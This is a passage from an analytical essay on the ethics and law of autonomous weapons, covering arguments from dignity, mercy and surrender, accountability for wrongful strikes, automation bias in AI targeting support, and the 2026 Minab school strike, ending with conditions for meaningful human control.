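That is true of the harm, but people can object to a process even if it did them no extra harm. Suppose two guilty defendants each get five years in prison, one from a judge who heard the case and the other from software whose output nobody checked. The second defendant has a grievance even though the sentences are the same. Asaro makes a similar argument, that due process includes a right to appeal to human understanding, and that software is not an acceptable substitute however well it performs.

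Many people seem to share the intuition. The ICRC's 2018 paper cites a 2015 survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, in which 60% said they would rather be attacked by remotely controlled weapons than by autonomous ones. A 2017 survey of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that had the same consequences. A lack of respect for human dignity was one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons. The ICRC warns that opinion polls cannot settle ethical questions. Some respondents may simply have trusted the machines less.

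The courtroom comparison is limited because soldiers asleep in a barracks, unlike defendants, get no hearing whether a human or a machine decides to attack them. Even if being targeted by a machine gives people a grievance, it isn't clear how much weight that grievance should have. Suppose that taking a town would kill 50 civilians with human-controlled weapons and 30 with autonomous ones. Heyns called the moral objection "an overriding consideration" that would hold even if the machines were proven to save lives overall. On that view, it would be right to let 20 more civilians die so that a human made each decision, and it is hard to believe that those 20 would agree.

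Asaro answers that armies need not choose between a lower death toll and a human decision. If software can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, it could advise a person who then decides, and the town would still get the lower death toll. This requires time to think and a radio link to the weapon, so it fails when the enemy jams the link. According to the ICRC, proponents of autonomous weapons claim the ability to keep attacking without communications as one of their advantages. The dignity argument is therefore persuasive where a person could decide about as well as the machine, or could decide with its help, but much weaker where insisting on a person would lead to many deaths.

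### Surrender and mercy

Human soldiers can also hold their fire. The law requires this when people surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but soldiers sometimes do it when the law does not require it. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding their intentions, "something a robot could not do". The ICRC's 2021 argument depends less on what robots can never do. The ICRC said that people surrender and react to wounds in such varied ways that no engineer can standardise these behaviours in a target profile.

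This argument applies to civilians and combatants alike, but it holds only as long as machines are bad at reading people. Heyns conceded that humans are not always better at this, since, as Arkin argued, a robot need not shoot early to protect itself. A robot that can wait also gives a frightened person more time to surrender.

A soldier can show mercy by sparing an enemy he may lawfully kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was so visibly a "fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon with a target profile for enemy soldiers would have fired. The ICRC likewise notes that a person controlling a weapon can decide not to attack even when the target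 fits the profile.

The ICRC believes the law requires some of this restraint by limiting force, even against a lawful target, to what is necessary in the circumstances. Many military lawyers reject that reading. If they are right, only the restraint of the person aiming protects soldiers like the one Orwell spared.

This works as an argument about saving lives only if soldiers show mercy often enough to matter, and more often than fear or hatred leads them to kill someone they should have spared. Nobody has counted either. Engineers might also program a weapon to ignore anyone who is running away, and the man with the trousers would still have lived. Someone could reply that a programmed rule is not mercy. That is probably right, but the objection is then about whether a person chose to spare him rather than how many people survive, which brings the argument back to moral agency.

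Mercy mainly benefits combatants, because the law already forbids attacks on civilians, though an officer may also call off a lawful strike out of pity for civilians nearby. Soldiers show mercy mostly in close fighting, though a drone pilot watching a video feed also has plenty of opportunity for it. The crew of a high-altitude bomber has little. Weapons that target individual people would replace the soldiers best placed to show mercy, so the argument from mercy supports a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons more strongly than limits on other autonomous weapons.

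### Could the danger to protected persons justify the ban alone?

In Vienna, Spoljaric gave two grounds for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans. "The ethical risks are too stark", she said, and "the potential for harm to protected persons is too high". Protected persons include civilians and anyone hors de combat. A government that finds arguments about dignity vague might hope to rely on the second ground alone.

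For now, the legal argument alone is probably enough to support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not bring a significant risk of breaking the law. The most likely exception is a fenced strip between two armies, covered by a sentry gun. Such guns already pick out human targets at some borders and bases. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise each shot, although manufacturers had offered versions that fire by themselves. A good fence would keep most civilians out, but wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be in danger.

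A ban can be justified even if a few uses of a weapon are safe. A well-marked minefield may endanger few civilians, yet most states gave up anti-personnel mines altogether, and the ICRC cites their treaty as a precedent. Those governments, however, had seen years of injuries from mines. There is no comparable record for autonomous weapons that target people, so a ban on this ground would be a precaution, and governments could reasonably want to revisit it if the weapons became good at recognising surrender. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners should put dignity first, because "technological fixes" could answer an argument based on distinguishing civilians from combatants.

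Sharkey's advice is nearly the opposite, and by pairing the two grounds, Spoljaric takes some account of both views. Only the ethical ground could make the ban permanent. It also has some basis in existing law through the Martens Clause of 1899. In cases that treaties don't cover, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons would probably violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal or only gives moral guidance, and with a new treaty they wouldn't have to settle that.

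### The crew inside the tank

Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could not attack a soldier standing beside a tank but could destroy the tank and kill the four soldiers inside. Nobody would have weighed their lives, the sensor would have registered only armour and engine heat, and the weapon would have been incapable of mercy. If these are the reasons for banning weapons that target people, the line between people and objects looks arbitrary.

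The ICRC has partly conceded this. In a 2018 paper, it said that weapons aimed at objects also kill the people in and around them, and that the ethical concerns might end up "even limiting" such weapons. In 2021 it said that the concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers human beings and are "most acute" for those that target people directly. But it was contrasting these with weapons aimed at unmanned objects such as missiles, and a crewed tank falls somewhere in between.

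Concern for protected persons explains much better than the moral arguments why the ban covers people but not tanks, because civilians rarely drive tanks and a person's legal status can change far faster than a tank's. Tank crews can surrender too, but they usually do so by climbing out, and the weapon may not target them once they are on foot. The mine treaty drew much the same line between people and vehicles. A government that relied on the moral arguments alone would have to explain why a tank's crew matters less than people on foot. Spoljaric therefore needs the danger to protected persons to explain why the ban excludes tanks, even though only the moral arguments could justify keeping the ban once machines had learned to recognise surrender.

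## Who is accountable, and how much human control is enough

In the joint UN-ICRC appeal of 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that "States and individuals remain accountable for any violations". In the ICRC's text of the August 2026 appeal, they feared that accountability would become "increasingly elusive" as responsibility became "harder to establish".

Humans, unlike machines, remain legally responsible for using force, as the ICRC explains in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. But to hold someone to account, prosecutors usually have to prove what that person intended or knew, or what risk they ignored. This becomes harder when hours pass between activation and strike, and when the operator, the commander and the engineers each understood only part of what the weapon would do.

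### One wrongful strike

Suppose an army releases an autonomous weapon over farmland for three hours to destroy armoured vehicles. After two hours, it hits a tractor pulling a trailer and kills nine farm workers.

The operator who activated the weapon is the obvious person to prosecute. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack on civilians is a war crime if the attacker acted wilfully. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took "wilfully" to include recklessness, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who sincerely expected the weapon to hit only tanks did not intend to attack farm workers. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if the operator had seen the weapon mistake tractors for tanks in training and launched it anyway. Some countries' military law also punishes negligence, usually with lighter penalties.

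Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator committed none either, there was no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Prosecutors could still charge the commander for ordering the attack, but they would have to prove intent or, in some courts, recklessness.

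The engineers may have trained the software without pictures of tractors. Convicting them of a crime would require proof that they knowingly contributed to it, and they may have finished their work years before the war. The families could sue the manufacturer for damages instead. But in the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that military contractors are generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

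A claim against the state does not require finding a guilty individual. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes a state responsible for everything its soldiers do in a war and requires it to pay compensation for violations. But the families would struggle to find a court to hear their claim. Governments are generally immune in foreign courts for what their armies do in war, and the International Court of Justice hears only cases between states that accept its jurisdiction. The state may also deny that it broke the law, since an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is not necessarily a violation of IHL.

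Most of these problems also arise when humans choose the target. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that even with better evidence, there would sometimes be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. He imagined weapons that learn from experience and make choices that neither their programmers nor their users can predict. Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or commanders for choices they did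 not control. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared the weapons to child soldiers, whom commanders cannot fully control and who are too young to take the full blame.

Defenders of existing law are right that states and commanders are already legally responsible for what their forces do, but in the tractor case that responsibility might not lead to a conviction or a payment.

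Another reply is that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians is to blame for that choice. Someone who lets an untested guard dog loose in a playground is to blame for what follows, even though the dog decides whom to bite. This answers Sparrow's own example well, because the more unpredictable the weapon, the more reckless it is to release it. The reply gets weaker as weapons improve. A commander whose weapon made one mistake in ten thousand realistic trials is hardly reckless to release it, and when it kills farm workers there may be nobody to blame. But the same is true when a well-made artillery shell falls short because of a hidden fault, and few people conclude from this that artillery is immoral.

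Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, accepts in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could commit a serious violation of IHL without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. That would not be a war crime, so she proposes that the state should pay without any finding of criminal fault. Similarly, companies that use explosives often have to pay for the damage even if they were careful. Her scheme would compensate the nine families and give armies a financial reason to test their weapons. It would not satisfy anyone who thinks a wrongful killing calls for a culprit, and governments would have to agree to let victims bring claims.

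Spoljaric's words support a weaker claim than Sparrow's. If responsibility is "harder to establish", somebody may well be responsible, but proving it is difficult. Guterres took a similar view at the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", which implies that someone could otherwise be blamed (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

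The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it also suggests a remedy short of a ban. Engineers can make a weapon record every sensor image and every command, which no soldier with a rifle does, and a treaty could require armies to keep those records for investigators. Investigators could not learn from the records why an opaque classifier mistook a tractor for a tank. The records would be much more useful for a predictable weapon, because investigators could compare what it did with what its user should have expected. The accountability argument therefore supports Spoljaric's proposed ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it does little to support her proposed ban on anti-personnel ones, since responsibility is no easier to prove when the weapon was aiming at a vehicle.

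### Software that only advises

Spoljaric discussed decision-support systems on 1 June 2024 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore. Spoljaric (2024) said that AI was accelerating decisions about whom and what to target in ways that "surpass human cognitive capacity" and so made those decisions worse. She wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons but did not ask for a ban on decision-support systems, only that human judgement "remain central", especially where lives and dignity are at risk.

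Faster software does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. If preparing a target takes ten minutes instead of a day, an army can use the time saved to check that target or to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks armies have mostly chosen to strike more. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators get very little time to review them.

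Even with enough time, people tend to trust a machine's suggestions more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. An analyst may follow bad advice despite evidence against it, or miss a danger because the software did not flag it. High volume makes both mistakes more likely, since an analyst who has seen two hundred correct suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

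*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested how 558 people responded to a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to say which it was. After the robot gave its advice, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The advice was random, but when it contradicted participants, they reversed themselves in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The task was deliberately hard and the participants were not trained operators, so soldiers with better evidence might resist bad advice more often.

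Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group got correct advice on all six cases, and the other got advice with deliberate errors on three. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Because the second group's average includes three cases with correct advice, the errors probably lowered scores on the other three by more than 12 percentage points.

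Much less is known about how militaries review targets in practice. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing a person the software had marked, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

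### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the country's south. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) puts the number of children at 123, and Iranian state media claimed 168 children and 14 adults.

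American forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti (2026) explained in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and that staff can use it to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. With Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

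There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school and that the intelligence was out of date. Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that, within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. The targeters believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but nobody had adequately updated the record. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump conceded that old intelligence or a mistake might have been to blame, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments could be AI-generated.

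Cohen's sources also said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets. This account is detailed and plausible but depends on anonymous sources.

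People disagree most about AI's role. In March, former military officials told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The compound had probably been on a target list that American forces had compiled over decades, and software that compared old and new images might have caught the change. By September, Outlook India was reporting that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) said the unreleased review also blamed cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

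These accounts are partly compatible. People let the record go out of date and overrode the warnings, but software that speeds up planning also leaves less time to notice a mistake. None of the reporting shows that AI picked the school as a target.

Spoljaric's proposed restrictions on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because people had chosen the site and approved the attack. The existing rule on precautions did apply, and Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Her request in Singapore covers this kind of software, but the word "central" is too vague to settle whether the army met it. If Cohen's sources are right, the software issued a correct warning and people ignored it, which weakens the case for treating a human decision as a safeguard in itself.

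Responsibility has also been hard to establish, although no autonomous weapon was involved. An independent investigator submitted a report in April, but US Central Command, which runs the war, has kept it from Congress. As of early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant intelligence. An official told Cohen that the investigation replaced that stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report". By late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Opaque software could make such inquiries harder, but a government can also prevent accountability by withholding evidence.

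### Four conditions for control

Human control means that a person, not the weapon, determines the use of force and its effects. That person must have enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene, which in practice requires time, information, the authority to refuse an attack and the power to stop it. An army would have to provide these in different ways for software that advises and for a weapon that selects its own targets.

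| | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A limit on how many targets each reviewer handles | A careful decision before release, covering a short period |
| Information | The age and source of the intelligence, and any evidence against the target | Test results from similar conditions, and knowledge of who is in the area |
| Authority to refuse | Freedom to reject a target without harming one's career | Freedom not to release the weapon |
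| Power to stop | A way to cancel before launch and, where possible, afterwards | A working link and off switch, or a very short active period |

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from that rate how long anyone spent on each, because many people can work at once and analysts had prepared many of the targets years earlier. Reviewers would normally have checked the list again in the day or two before the strike. The important questions are whether they had time to look at recent images and whether anyone expected them to.

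The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. It also reported that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with services such as Google Maps. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI to check targets could strengthen human control if it gives reviewers reasons to doubt a target as well as reasons to strike.

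Warnings do little good if a commander in a hurry can dismiss them. The software could block any target based on old intelligence until a named officer rechecked it or signed a written reason for going ahead. This would slow some strikes and leave investigators a record of who knew what.

Armies could test whether their reviewers are in control. If a team approves 980 of 1,000 suggested targets, the software may be very good or the team may be approving almost anything. Airports test luggage screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. An army could plant false targets in the queue, with safeguards to prevent anyone from firing at them, and count how many the reviewers rejected. If the reviewers missed most of the fakes, the army would need to give them more time or better information, or strike fewer targets.

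Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision after the strike, not whether a human or a machine made it. He also said militaries rarely ask for software features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

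A ship defending itself against missiles may have only seconds to respond, and a person who must approve each shot in that time has little real control. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. A crew can exercise more judgement before an attack, when it decides where to switch on an automatic defence, what it may fire at and how long it stays active. Spoljaric's proposed limits on autonomous weapons apply to those earlier decisions.
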